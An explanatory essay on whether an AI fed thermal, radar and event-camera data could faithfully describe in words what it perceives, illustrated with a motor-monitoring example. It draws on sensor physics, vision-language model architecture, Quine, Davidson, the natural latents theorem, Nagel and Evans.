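# Whether an AI with non-human senses and timescales could explain what it perceives in human language

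## Sensors, representations and reports

Some artificial intelligence systems take in signals that no person can sense. A language model, the kind of program that writes a chatbot's replies, can receive data from a thermal camera, a radar unit or a chip that logs changes in brightness to the microsecond, and a user can ask it in English what is happening. *Beyond Omni* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents UniSense, a system that answers questions about eight kinds of sensor data, including heat, radar echoes, touch and gas sensor readings. Such systems raise the question of whether a machine with senses and timescales unlike any person's could accurately say in human language what it perceives, and whether people would have reason to believe it.

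A system perceives heat, in the sense used here, if heat affects its sensors and the effect reaches the parts that produce its output. This definition leaves open whether the system experiences anything. A sensor is a device that turns a physical quantity, such as light, heat or pressure, into numbers. A report is what the system says, in words, about what it perceives. Several stages of computation lie between the sensor and the report, and any of them can lose information or add something that wasn't in the sensor data.

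### Three sensors that people lack

A thermal camera detects the infrared radiation that objects give off and converts its strength into an estimate of surface temperature. *A Review of Fault Diagnosis Methods for Rotating Machinery Using Infrared Thermography* explains that this conversion uses the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which states that the power a surface radiates grows with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The resulting image looks like a photograph, but its bright patches usually show warmer surfaces rather than more visible light.

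A radar unit sends out radio waves and receives their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to the object that reflected it, and the shift in its frequency, the Doppler shift, gives how fast the object is approaching or receding. In the radar data that UniSense handles, each moment is a set of points, each with five numbers: three spatial coordinates, a Doppler value and the intensity of the echo. The data do not include colours or printed letters.

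The event camera is probably the least familiar of the three. An ordinary video camera records whole frames at fixed intervals, perhaps 30 a second. An event camera has no frames, and each of its pixels works alone. Gallego, Delbrück and colleagues (2019), in *Event-based Vision*, describe the cycle. The pixel stores the logarithm of the brightness at the time of its last event, compares it continuously with the present value, and sends out a new event once the difference reaches a threshold C:

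log I(now) − log I(at the last event) = ±C

Each event from an event camera consists of the pixel's position, the time, and a single bit for "brighter" or "darker". The threshold for triggering an event is typically a 10% to 50% change in illumination, and the time stamps have microsecond resolution. A fast-moving edge produces a large number of events, while a still scene under steady light produces almost none.

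### A motor watched by two cameras

Suppose a system watches an electric motor through a thermal camera and an event camera, and an engineer asks it what it perceives. The system is imaginary, but engineers already use both kinds of camera on motors. *Assessment of a 40-year-old induction motor* includes a thermal image of the motor at 90% load, with surface temperatures from 36 °C to 93.6 °C in 29 °C air. The vibration measurements came from a separate meter.

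An event camera could have supplied that measurement. *Non-Invasive Qualitative Vibration Analysis using Event Camera* (2024) mapped the vibration of a motor at 40 to 50 cycles a second, and a review, *Hardware, Algorithms, and Applications of the Neuromorphic Vision Sensor* (2025), describes vibration tracking about as accurate as that of expensive laser instruments. Event cameras can also measure speed of rotation. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *High Speed Rotation Estimation with Dynamic Vision Sensors*, built an event-camera tachometer whose uses include calibrating electric motors. *EE3P* (2024) measured periodic motion with a relative error below 0.04%, which is less than one revolution a minute for a motor running at 1,500.

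The engineer beside the machine can feel its warmth and hear its hum, but she cannot see how the heat spreads over the casing or follow each stroke of the vibration by eye. The programs just described would help her, but each does one job and outputs numbers or a map. A system that answers her in sentences needs more components.

### From sensor to sentence

Errors can enter at the sensor. The temperature a thermal camera displays is a calculated value, as Ullah, Ullah and colleagues (2026) stress in *Emissivity Correction Changes the Maintenance Decision*. The radiation reaching the lens combines what the object emits, what it reflects from its surroundings and what the air adds. To separate these, the software needs the surface's emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 for how efficiently it radiates, but operators commonly set one value for the whole picture. Under a single setting, two parts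 both at 60 °C, one with an emissivity of 0.3 (some weathered metal) and the other 0.9 (glazed porcelain), appear 24 K apart. A bare shaft and the painted casing beside it could likewise appear to differ in temperature when they are equally hot.

That error is large compared with the signal the engineer cares about. *Thermographic Fault Diagnosis of Ventilation in BLDC Motors* cites a measurement in which a faulty motor bearing and a healthy one differed by 1.8 °C. Comparing similar surfaces avoids much of the problem. Ullah and colleagues tried to assign a maintenance grade to 765 images of electrical equipment, and for 48.4% of them the absolute temperature was not enough to determine the grade with 80% confidence. When they compared each part with a similar-looking surface in the same image, the share fell to 5.9%, or 12.2% once they allowed for noise in the reference surface. So it is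 safer for the system to report "this bearing is warmer than the matching one" than "this bearing is at 71 °C".

The event camera also loses information. It does not record changes smaller than its threshold, and it misses very fast changes because the pixel's circuits smooth them out. Gallego and colleagues give a limit of about 3,000 cycles a second for one sensor in bright light, and about 300 when the light is a thousand times weaker. If too many events occur at once, the shared output line saturates and their recorded times shift. A microsecond time stamp therefore does not guarantee microsecond accuracy. *Characterization of Event-Based Vision Sensors for High-Speed Optical Instrumentation* (2026) makes this point about a current sensor whose pixels have a nominal dead time of about 19 microseconds even at the fastest setting. Other events record real changes in light that have nothing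 to do with the motor. In the experiments of *Non-Invasive Qualitative Vibration Analysis using Event Camera*, flicker from LED ceiling lights repeatedly appeared in the data, and a system that failed to filter it out might report it as vibration in the machine.

Software then converts the sensor's output into a form that a neural network accepts, which can discard the information that made the sensor worth having. In *How Far Can Frozen Vision-Language Models Go on Event Data?*, Mobin, Shamil and Arefeen (2026) worked with clips that group events into 8 to 32 successive time bins, without recording when each event occurred within its bin. For most tasks, they drew selected bins as red and blue dots on white, tiled them into one picture and gave it to an ordinary vision-language model, which combines a language model with an image encoder to answer questions about pictures. Each event colours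 one pixel, so a pixel that fired twenty times within a bin can leave the same dot as one that fired once. The sequence of bins would still show that the motor's casing moved, but probably not how fast it vibrated.

Thermal data are easier to feed into an image network because they already form an image. In *Thermo-VL*, Thushara, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2026) copy the single heat channel into the three channels where the network expects red, green and blue, which adds no false information. They warn against the common workaround of converting the heat image into an imitation colour photograph, because the conversion may invent details that seem to come from visible light and suppress information that only the thermal image contained.

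The sensor data then goes to the encoder, the part of a neural network that turns it into a representation, which is the pattern of numbers that stands for what the system has taken in. An activation is the list of numbers at one point in the network while it handles one input. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines three models in which the encoder receives a picture as 576 patches and produces a list of between 1,024 and 1,280 numbers for each patch. Training, rather than a designer, determines what each number means. An encoder tends to keep the distinctions that were useful in training, and it may fail to distinguish two states of a motor if its training never required it to.

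Researchers can use a probe to test whether a distinction has survived. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to find out what information they hold. For the motor, researchers might record activations while the system monitors machines with good bearings and machines with worn ones, train the probe on half of the recordings and see whether it sorts the other half correctly. Success would show that the information is present at that point in the network, but not that the system uses it in its report.

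A language model cannot take the encoder's output as it stands, because it works on lists of a different length, the ones that stand for pieces of words. A further layer, the connector or projector, converts the one into the other. In simplified form, the arrangement that Li and colleagues set out is

answer = language model(connector(encoder(image)), question)

Some connectors keep one list for each patch. Others reduce the number of lists, from 576 to 144 in the model Qwen2.5-VL and to 64 in Idefics2. To measure how much the connector changes, Li and colleagues found each image's nearest neighbours in the encoder's output and counted how many were still nearest neighbours after conversion. About half remained in Idefics2 and a third model, LLaVA, but just over 10% remained in Qwen2.5-VL.

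Reshuffling does not necessarily lose information, however. On a test of finding matching pictures among 200 species of birds, conversion made LLaVA and Idefics2 worse, but it raised Qwen2.5-VL's recall within the first five results from 11.74% to 26.44%. The irreparable harm comes from collapse, when the connector gives the same output for two states that differed in the encoder's output. *Position* (2025), a theoretical paper on vision-language models, argues that no further computation on the text side can then recover the difference. Mathematically this is close to a truism, but it limits what any report can contain. How close current systems come to that limit is hard to judge from their design. UniSense, for example, takes in at most 32 frames of 64 radar points, about 10,000 numbers, merges the points of each frame into one list, and passes 16 lists to the language model. Those lists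 are long, so their number alone does not show how much information has survived.

The language model now generates the report, a fragment of a word at a time. At each step it computes which continuations are probable given the converted sensor data, the question and the words already produced. It produces fluent text whether or not the sensor data are enough to answer the question. If the engineer asks "Is the bearing worn?", the question by itself makes sentences about worn bearings more likely. Mobin and colleagues found that their system, which answered 62% of its test questions correctly, favoured the first two options on one set of multiple-choice questions. This bias did not come from what the event camera recorded. A confabulation is a fluent but false statement about an input or an internal state that is not marked as a guess.

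The system learns which words go with which signals from pairs of sensor data and text, and other models have often written or edited the text. Xiong and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.1 to refine their radar captions, guided by the name of the recorded action, so a caption may include what usually accompanies that action as well as what the radar registered. Thushara and colleagues enlarged their training set with thermal images that another program had generated from ordinary photographs. The temperatures in those images are estimates of how warm such things usually are, but a faulty motor departs from its usual temperature.

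### What the engineer might be asking for

The engineer's question, "What do you perceive?", could mean at least three things. She may want a true account of where the motor is hot, how fast it turns and whether it shakes more than it should. She can check that account with a contact thermometer and a vibration meter, without knowing anything about the system's internals.

She may instead want a true account of what the system represents, meaning the information its activations hold and how that information affected the answer. To check such an account, somebody has to examine the activations, with probes or in some other way, because a vibration meter doesn't measure them. A report is faithful if it matches what the system represents or computes, whether or not it sounds plausible.

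A report can be faithful to the system's representation but false of the motor, or the reverse. Suppose that a wrong emissivity setting makes the shaft look 24 K cooler than the casing, and the system reports a cool shaft. The report matches the representation but is wrong about the motor. Or suppose the system says that a bearing is worn and cites a warm patch, when the wording of the question produced the answer and the patch had no influence on it. If the bearing happens to be worn, the engineer has a correct diagnosis but a false explanation of how the system reached it.

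Or she may want a sense of what it is like to perceive a motor as heat and microsecond flicker, in the way that the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. There is something to convey only if the system has experience. The other two requests do not depend on this, because a system with no experience could accurately describe both the motor and its own representation, and a system with a rich inner life could get both wrong. Describing motors well is therefore not enough to show that a system has experience, and doubt about its experience is no reason to distrust its account of the bearing.

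There are four main views on how well an AI could explain what it perceives. The first is that machines and people live in the same world, so most of what a machine finds in it will be translatable into human language. The second is that some part of perception cannot be put into words at all, however able the speaker. The third is that existing vocabulary is inadequate, and people would need new words and training in how to use them before they could understand the system's explanations. The fourth is that people should not rely on a system's reports of what it perceives, because the reports could be fluent but wrong in ways people could not detect.

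## The view that a shared world makes translation possible

When a machine and an engineer monitor the same motor, a hot bearing affects both the machine's thermal camera and the engineer's thermometer. Optimists about translation expect both observers to form some equivalent of the concept "hot bearing", so that they only need to match words. The main difficulty for this view is that two observers can agree about everything they observe and still explain it differently.

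### Same predictions, different models

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave this problem its best-known form. *The Underdetermination of Theory by Data* (2012) quotes his claim that two physical theories can be "logically incompatible and empirically equivalent". Such theories contradict each other, yet every possible observation fits both.

Some of these conflicts are only verbal. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, imagined swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory. The new version contradicts the old one, but a translator can resolve the conflict by swapping the words back. Quine left open the harder question of whether every theory also has a rival that no redefinition of terms can turn into the original. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, proved that such rivals exist for every consistent theory that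 is written in formal logic, has axioms a computer could list, and posits infinitely many theoretical entities. The proof does not show that any observer would arrive at such a rival by learning from the world.

Quine drew a stronger conclusion about language, that nothing in the world settles which translation of a word is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out his example of a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "gavagai". "Rabbit" fits every such occasion, but so do "undetached rabbit part" and "momentary stage of a rabbit", because wherever one is present the others are too. The translator might point to the ear and then the foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first have to translate "the same as", and the native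 phrase could mean "part of the same rabbit as". Quine also argued, from the existence of rival theories, that whole sentences have no uniquely correct translation. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this was just the usual shortage of evidence, which also affects theories about tables and trees without leading anyone to deny that there are facts about them. Quine answered that translation would stay open even after a theory of nature had fixed all the physical facts.

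If Quine is right, an unfamiliar signal from the machine could mean "hot bearing" or "hot stage of a bearing", and no test would decide between them. An engineer who has to decide whether to stop the motor can ignore the difference. The same indeterminacy would arise between two speakers of English, so it is no special obstacle to understanding a machine. Several of Quine's critics find it absurd that the indeterminacy extends to English speakers, because this implies that people have no determinate meaning in mind when they use their own words.

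Quine accepted that translation works in practice. The translator chooses "rabbit" because she assumes the speaker is a rational person who, like her, believes in rabbits. That assumption is less safe with a system whose sensor registers changes in brightness microsecond by microsecond, since momentary stages of a rabbit might be more natural units for it than whole rabbits.

### Whether anyone could recognize an untranslatable language

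The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a complete failure of translation makes no sense. One short argument for this is that any evidence that people cannot interpret some activity is equally evidence that the activity is not speech. Davidson accepted the conclusion but thought this argument was too quick, because it comes close to making translatability part of the definition of a language.

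Davidson's longer argument examines what an untranslatable conceptual scheme, a system of categories for making sense of experience, could be. Defenders of the idea usually say that a scheme organizes the world or that it fits the evidence. To organize something, there must be several things to arrange, such as the shoes and shirts in a closet. A language that picks out things or events in order to arrange them must already be much like ours. Fitting all possible evidence adds nothing to being true, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. Davidson took his account of truth from the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to give the conditions under which each of its sentences is true. An English speaker who states those conditions for a foreign sentence has translated it. Davidson concluded that nobody understands what truth in a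 language would be apart from translation.

An intermediary would not help us understand a language we cannot translate. Davidson imagines a Saturnian whose language we can translate and who claims to translate Plutonian, which we cannot. We would have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly. The same doubt arises if one AI system offers to translate for another.

Davidson also held that, to begin translating, an interpreter has to assume that the speaker is right about most things and match each sentence to the circumstances in which the speaker accepts it. He called this assumption charity and thought it unavoidable. If a companion with good eyesight calls a passing ketch a yawl, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently and hasn't misjudged the position of the mast. An engineer could begin the same way with a machine that produced unknown strings of symbols, by noting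 which string appears when a bearing is hot. She can skip this step with current systems because they learned English from text that people wrote.

The argument is strong against the possibility of a machine that talks constantly and meaningfully about the world in sentences we can never understand, but weaker against partial failures of translation. Davidson allowed that one language may have predicates that match none in another, and said that a background of successful translation makes such local gaps intelligible. A machine with one extra sense could easily produce such a gap. Engineers might understand nearly everything it said about the motor but have no equivalent for one of its terms.

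The argument also concerns speech, and a machine may never put much of what it represents into words. Its activations can hold distinctions that its output doesn't convey, even when that output is ordinary English. The principle of charity, which assumes that a speaker is right about most things, raises a further difficulty because people who distrust machine reports reject that assumption for machines. Davidson allowed for errors that a listener can explain, but a listener has no obvious way to explain a confabulated report.

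A less damaging objection comes from *In defence of a Dogma* (2004), which accuses Davidson of equivocating and argues that there could be alternative conceptual schemes even if every language can be translated. Optimists can grant this, since the engineer needs a translation whether or not she and the machine share a scheme.

### Shared constraints and shared concepts

Davidson gives no reason to expect that a machine would develop concepts like ours, but Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, offered one in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He was writing about extraterrestrials but applied the argument to all problem solvers. They all have limited space, time and materials, and he thought these limits would push them towards similar ideas.

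His case for the concept of an object shows how this is supposed to work. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features. A system that stored whole scenes would almost never encounter the same one twice, so it could not learn from experience. It would do better to divide each scene into things that stay mostly the same while their surroundings change. It also needs some notion of cause to work out which of its actions will make a difference.

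Minsky supported this with an experiment. He and his student Daniel Bobrow listed the simplest possible computer programs, in the form Alan Turing described in 1936, and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped at once, many erased their input, and most fell into endless loops. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols one symbol longer, which Minsky took to be the beginning of counting. He inferred that a mind that tries simple processes first will find arithmetic long before any rival to it, because the nearest rivals are far more complicated. A number system that skips 4, for example, has to change the properties of all the other numbers, and it ends up as ordinary arithmetic with new names, which is as harmless as Quine's swap of "electron" and "molecule".

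Minsky called his own arguments "very weak". He assumed that the aliens would want to cooperate, and he thought communication might fail with beings that had evolved far beyond us. He also expected the principle to fail for complicated things, which can have many variations. Numbers, objects, causes and comparisons can describe much about a motor, so the argument somewhat supports the idea that a machine could report a temperature or a speed. It offers much less support for the idea that a machine could explain the pattern of heat and movement that comes before a particular kind of failure, since there may be many equally good ways to divide such patterns into types.

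People can describe things they cannot sense. Technicians describe hot spots on a transformer though they cannot see infrared, and sonographers use sound far too high to hear to measure a fetus and tell the parents its length. The instrument turns the unfamiliar quantity into a picture or a number, which lets people describe it with familiar words such as "warmer", "nearer" and "faster". Much of what an unfamiliar sense reveals about the world consists of relations like these. Whether the words also convey what it is like to have that sense is a separate question, which Nagel raised about bats.

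Differences in speakers' senses do not seem to prevent understanding either. The linguist Sheri Wells-Jensen, who is blind, observed in a 2018 interview, Scientific American's *What Linguistics Can Tell Us about Talking to Aliens*, that blind people learn the languages of the sighted people around them. She thought she could learn a word that a three-handed speaker might use for a third direction besides left and right. But she left open whether languages would become steadily harder as bodies diverged or would at some point become impossible for a human brain to understand. Blind and sighted people have almost everything else in common, so their success is encouraging but does not show that a machine could do the same.

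### When translation is guaranteed

The arguments so far make shared concepts plausible but don't establish which concepts two observers must share. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give a mathematical answer in *Natural Latents*. They start from Quine's problem that two models can make the same predictions but differ internally, and note that concepts still seem to converge in practice. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could refer to, and different neural networks appear to form similar representations.

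The setting has two observers, here the machine and the engineer, who each have a model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂, which are quantities in the world that an observer can measure. Both models assign the same probability to every combination of values. Each model also contains a latent, an unobserved quantity that explains how the observables are related. The machine's latent may be quite different from the engineer's.

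Two properties of a latent matter. A latent Λ *mediates* between the observables if, once its value is known, learning X₁ tells an observer nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The bias of a die mediates between two batches of rolls, because the only thing the first batch reveals about the second is the bias. A latent is *redundant* if an observer can work it out from either observable alone:

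Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of a photograph if each patch shows the colour. A latent is natural if it is redundant in this way and if, once it is known, each part reveals almost nothing more about distant parts. Temperature is a natural latent for a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable portion of the gas gives the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in one portion reveal almost nothing about those in a distant one.

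The theorem is that the machine's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the engineer's, whatever mediating latent she uses, if and only if the machine's latent is natural.

1. Let M be any latent that mediates and R any latent that is redundant. Fix a value of M. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
2. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are the same quantity, R. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it does not vary. So once M is fixed, R is fixed, which means that a mediator determines anything redundant.
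3. Suppose the machine's latent is natural. It is therefore redundant. The engineer's latent mediates, by assumption, so it determines the machine's.
4. Suppose instead that the machine only knows that its latent will be a function of the engineer's, whichever mediator she uses. She could use X₁ itself, since fixing X₁ leaves nothing for X₂ to reveal about it. She could equally use X₂. The machine's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, so it is redundant. It already mediates, so it is natural.

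If both observers use natural latents, each determines the other, and the two hold the same information in different forms.

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved a version of their theorem that allows for errors. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by ε_med bits and each observable alone leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about the redundant latent, the mediator leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits. Their example is a coin of unknown bias, tossed in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly between the batches. The more common result in the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. By the theorem, the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

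The theorem applies to timescales as well as senses. In some systems, one part of the state stays fixed over a long period while the rest gets scrambled. The fixed part is then approximately a natural latent between the state at the start and the state at the end. Wear in a bearing, for example, is still there an hour later for both fast and slow observers. The exact position of the casing at a given microsecond leaves little trace in later readings, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that kind of detail.

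### The motor as a worked example

Let the latent be whether the bearing is hot or cool, with each equally likely. The thermal camera's reading X₁ and the engineer's thermometer reading X₂ each say "hot" or "cool", each matches the truth 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. Before any reading, the uncertainty is one bit. After either reading it is

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

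The latent mediates exactly, because only the state of the bearing links the two readings. It is also nearly redundant, and so nearly natural. The bound is 0 + 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 bits. The engineer may divide up the world differently from the machine, but if her latent accounts for all the dependence between the two readings, it leaves on average at most 0.16 bits of doubt about what the machine means by "hot".

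More readings would tighten the bound. If each instrument took three readings with independent errors, the uncertainty left by either set would fall to about 0.002 bits. Repetition would not reduce an error that recurs every time, such as a wrong emissivity setting. An error common to both instruments would be worse, because the readings would then agree for a reason other than the state of the bearing, and "hot or cool" would no longer mediate.

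Now suppose that the machine also has an event camera, which shows whether the casing is trembling in a pattern too fast and faint for the engineer to notice. The tremor is equally likely to be present or absent, whatever the heat. The machine's latent now includes both heat and tremor, which together have two bits of uncertainty. The machine's sensors leave 0.08 bits of that uncertainty. The engineer's thermometer leaves 1.08 bits because it doesn't detect the tremor, so redundancy fails by a full bit.

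"Hot or cool" still accounts for everything that connects the engineer's thermometer with the machine's sensors, so she can predict as well as the machine does using a latent that contains nothing about the tremor. But she cannot compute from "hot or cool" whether the casing trembles. The guarantee therefore no longer holds for the pair, although the part about heat still has its own guarantee.

### What the guarantee leaves open

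The theorem applies only to observables for which both observers have the same probabilities. A new sense adds observables that are missing from the person's model, but an instrument may supply them. If the engineer gets a vibration meter that detects the tremor correctly 99% of the time, with errors unrelated to those of her thermometer, her uncertainty about the pair falls from 1.08 bits to about 0.16, and the pair is nearly natural again. Artificial senses have an advantage here over an extraterrestrial's, because every sensor turns what it detects into numbers that people can record and plot. But people also need a model that predicts those numbers. An engineer could store every event from an event camera and have no idea which patterns to expect.

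Two observers can almost agree about the observables and still have very different latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post by the same pair of researchers, describes two observers of a channel that carries a million bits. One is nearly certain that the output copies the input, and the other is nearly certain that the two are unrelated. Each would need about 50 bits of evidence to change its mind. That is small compared with a million, yet the first observer's natural latent contains the whole message and the second's is empty. Choosing the latents by a particular recipe limits the damage, though the post calls the resulting bound "mediocre". A commenter doubted that systems trained on somewhat different data would differ in this way. That is a fair reply, and it means that whether real systems converge has to be measured.

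The motor example also relied on coarse readings. If both instruments report degrees, "hot or cool" is no longer a mediator. An engineer who knows that the bearing is hot can still learn something about the thermometer's reading from the camera's, because 90 °C on one makes 90 °C on the other more likely. The temperature itself would be a mediator, and English can express it in numbers. But many everyday words are as coarse as "hot", and the theorem does not cover a listener whose concepts leave some of the dependence between the observables unexplained.

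Even where the guarantee holds, it ensures only that a function exists, not that a short sentence can express it. Suppose that a yes-or-no latent in the machine depends on 30 yes-or-no features that the engineer already has words for. Those features have 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, and if the function follows no simple rule, the engineer can state it only by listing the answer for every combination. Wentworth and Lorell say that observers would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents. They also suggest that systems with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, because these are the smallest quantities that mediate. This would favour compact concepts, much as Minsky's simplicity did, but it is an expectation and not part of the proof.

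A latent that fails the condition may still be translatable. The guarantee is demanding because it must cover every mediating latent the engineer might use, even a bare copy of her thermometer reading. But the engineer has her own particular concepts. If she has learned from years of work with vibration meters to track tremor as well as heat, her latent already determines the machine's, and she can learn what the machine has detected from the sentence "the casing is trembling".

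## The view that part of what is perceived cannot be put into words

When an AI reports that "the casing is trembling," an engineer learns that the motor is shaking but not how the tremor seems to the AI, if it seems any way at all. Nagel (1974) argued in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* that only a creature capable of a similar experience can understand what that experience is like. Gareth Evans argued that people perceive finer differences than they have concepts for. A more recent argument, from information theory, is that the part of a state that resists description is the information lost when a speaker turns the state into a short message. These arguments are easy to confuse, but any one of them could be right even if the other two were wrong.

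### What sonar is like for a bat

Bats find their way by shrieking and detecting the echoes. They can judge distance, size, shape, motion and texture this way about as precisely as people do by sight. Nagel took it for granted that bats have experiences, since they are mammals. But sonar works like no human sense, so there is no reason to suppose that it feels like seeing or hearing. Imagination doesn't help much. A woman who pictures herself with webbed arms, catching insects in her mouth at dusk, learns at best what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. She can form only a "schematic conception" of the bat's experience, for example that sonar is a kind of three-dimensional forward perception and that bats feel some version of pain, fear and hunger.

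On this argument, more research on the bat's brain would not fill the gap. A scientist with different senses could understand how the bat's neurons work, but it seems that only creatures with a similar point of view can grasp what sonar is like for the bat. Science usually advances by setting the observer's point of view aside. When physicists discovered that sound is a wave in air, they left out how it sounds. If they did the same with an experience, they would leave out what they wanted to explain. Nagel concluded that there are facts that no human language can express, and that people can have good reason to believe in such facts anyway. Martians who failed to imagine human experience would be wrong to decide that being human is not like anything in particular.

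Two very different observers can still describe the same world. In Nagel's example, a Martian scientist without vision could understand lightning and rainbows as physical phenomena, but never how they look to people. Members of different species can refer to a common reality because their own viewpoints are not part of it. A hot bearing is part of that common reality, so the argument casts doubt only on whether the engineer could learn what it is like to perceive the bearing as the machine does.

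The barrier is also a matter of degree. Nagel thought it existed even between people, since he could not grasp the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth. He added in a footnote that some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and that someone who knew what this was like might roughly imagine a bat's sonar. By the same reasoning, a person who has felt the warmth of a stove across a room might have a faint idea of a thermal sense. It is harder to think of a human experience that would help someone imagine brightness changes timed in microseconds.

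A machine may not have any experience to imagine. Nagel pointed out that a robot could behave like a person and have all the same functional states while experiencing nothing. A machine's vivid description of how heat feels would therefore be weak evidence that it feels heat, particularly if it learned to talk from people's descriptions of their own experiences.

### Describing the structure of an experience

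At the end of his essay, Nagel proposed an "objective phenomenology", a method of describing experiences, at least in part, in terms that creatures incapable of having them could understand. He suggested that researchers might start with people and try to explain to someone blind from birth what it is like to see. He thought comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" were of little use. He had more hope for describing the structural features of perception, though he expected that anyone who tried would "reach a blank wall eventually".

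A structural description of colour could use a common model that places every colour in a space with three dimensions (hue, saturation and brightness), where similar colours lie close together. Someone who has never seen can learn from the model that orange lies between red and yellow, and that the hues form a loop while brightness runs from dark to light. She can then work out which of two pairs of colours looks more alike. *Quality space computations for consciousness* (Fleming and Shea, 2024) discusses the hypothesis that people experience each sensory state in relation to other possible ones. If that is right, describing these relations captures much of the experience.

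Researchers could describe the system that watches the motor in a similar way. They might show it thousands of heat patterns, measure how similar its activations are for each pair, and report how many dimensions are needed to account for the similarities. The engineer could understand that report without being able to sense infrared. But the report would be about the system's representation. It would describe an experience only if the system has one and that experience has the same structure as the activations, and the measurements do not establish either condition.

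Even a correct structural description leaves something out. Suppose the engineer learns that one of the machine's senses varies along a single dimension from weak to strong and registers small changes best in the middle of its range. That description could fit a sense of warmth, loudness or brightness. *Toward an objective phenomenological vocabulary* (2013) takes up the trumpet example and argues, in terms borrowed from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, that seeing scarlet and hearing a trumpet's blare do share a structure. If so, a blind person can learn more from the comparison than Nagel allowed. Yet someone who knew only the shared structure could not say which experience was the colour, and that is roughly where one would expect to find Nagel's blank wall.

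Daniel Dennett rejected this view. He held that anything interesting about a bat's consciousness could be observed from outside. Sonar has a short range, for example, so researchers already know that a bat is not aware of distant objects through it. If Dennett was right, an engineer who knew everything about how an AI sorts and uses its thermal data would have nothing further to learn about what the AI perceives. The disagreement is over whether anything remains once structure and behaviour have been described. It is hard to see how an experiment on an AI's reports could settle this, since both sides expect the same reports.

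Nagel is less pessimistic than his reputation suggests. In a later reply to a critic, he complained that she had misrepresented him as claiming that people can know nothing about what it is like to be a bat. He wrote that biologists had by then discovered a good deal about bats' experiences, and that their results were just what he had meant by an objective phenomenology.

### More shades than names

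Evans's argument in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) applies even to familiar senses. A person looking at a paint chart can tell apart many more shades than she has colour concepts for, so what she perceives seems finer-grained than what she can think or say. Similarly, if a thermal camera distinguished 1,000 levels of heat and its owner had only ten words for them, from "freezing" to "scorching", each word would have to cover about 100 levels.

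John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that the person looking at the chart can simply say "that shade". With the sample in front of her, the phrase expresses a concept exactly as fine-grained as her perception. McDowell added that to have a concept of the shade, she must be able to recognize it again, at least for a short time after the sample has gone. This condition leaves his reply open to the objection that people can often tell two shades apart side by side but cannot say a minute later which of them they saw.

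The reply may work as an account of a perceiver's own thoughts, but when the perceiver is talking to someone else, it also assumes that the hearer can pick out the same thing. Two people looking at the same paint chart can easily do this. It is less clear whether an engineer who cannot see heat can do it when the machine displays an arrow pointing along a bearing and says "that temperature".

She knows which quantity the machine is talking about, because she knows what temperature is and can see the bearing. She can measure it with a thermometer. But she could not recognize the same temperature in another bearing by looking, so she lacks the ability McDowell requires. She can refer to the temperature without having the concept the machine's phrase was supposed to give her.

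This hardly matters for temperature, because a number such as "level 612" or "71.3 °C" is as fine as the camera's reading, and the engineer can check it with her own instrument. Evans's argument is therefore weak wherever people already have a scale for the quantity, since they can make the scale as fine as they like without naming each point on it.

The argument is stronger for a pattern that nobody has learned to measure. Suppose the machine distinguishes two kinds of tremor with the same speed and strength, and it says "that kind of tremor" while the motor runs. The engineer feels a faint hum with either kind. Pointing at the motor doesn't show her which aspect of it the machine means, any more than pointing at a rabbit shows Quine's translator what "gavagai" means. But if the machine plots the two tremors on a screen, she may see that one trace has a notch where the other is smooth. The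 plot gives her a sample she can perceive in place of the one she couldn't, so she can now say "that shape" and recognize it tomorrow.

This solution works only if she has the plot in front of her and it shows the difference in a form she can perceive. Over the telephone, she cannot know what "that kind of tremor" refers to, so the machine needs a description or a new word she has already learned.

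### Ineffability as lost information

Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, offer a way to measure how much a description leaves out. They define the richness of a state as its entropy, the average number of yes-or-no answers that it takes to specify which state a system is in. A state is rich if there are many possible alternatives, all about equally likely. They define ineffability as the uncertainty that remains about the state once the message is known:

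H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y)

Here X is the state, Y is the message, H(X) is the richness of the state and I(X;Y) is the information that the state and message share. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the state that remains once the message is known. The same kind of quantity measures a lack of redundancy in the natural latents theorem.

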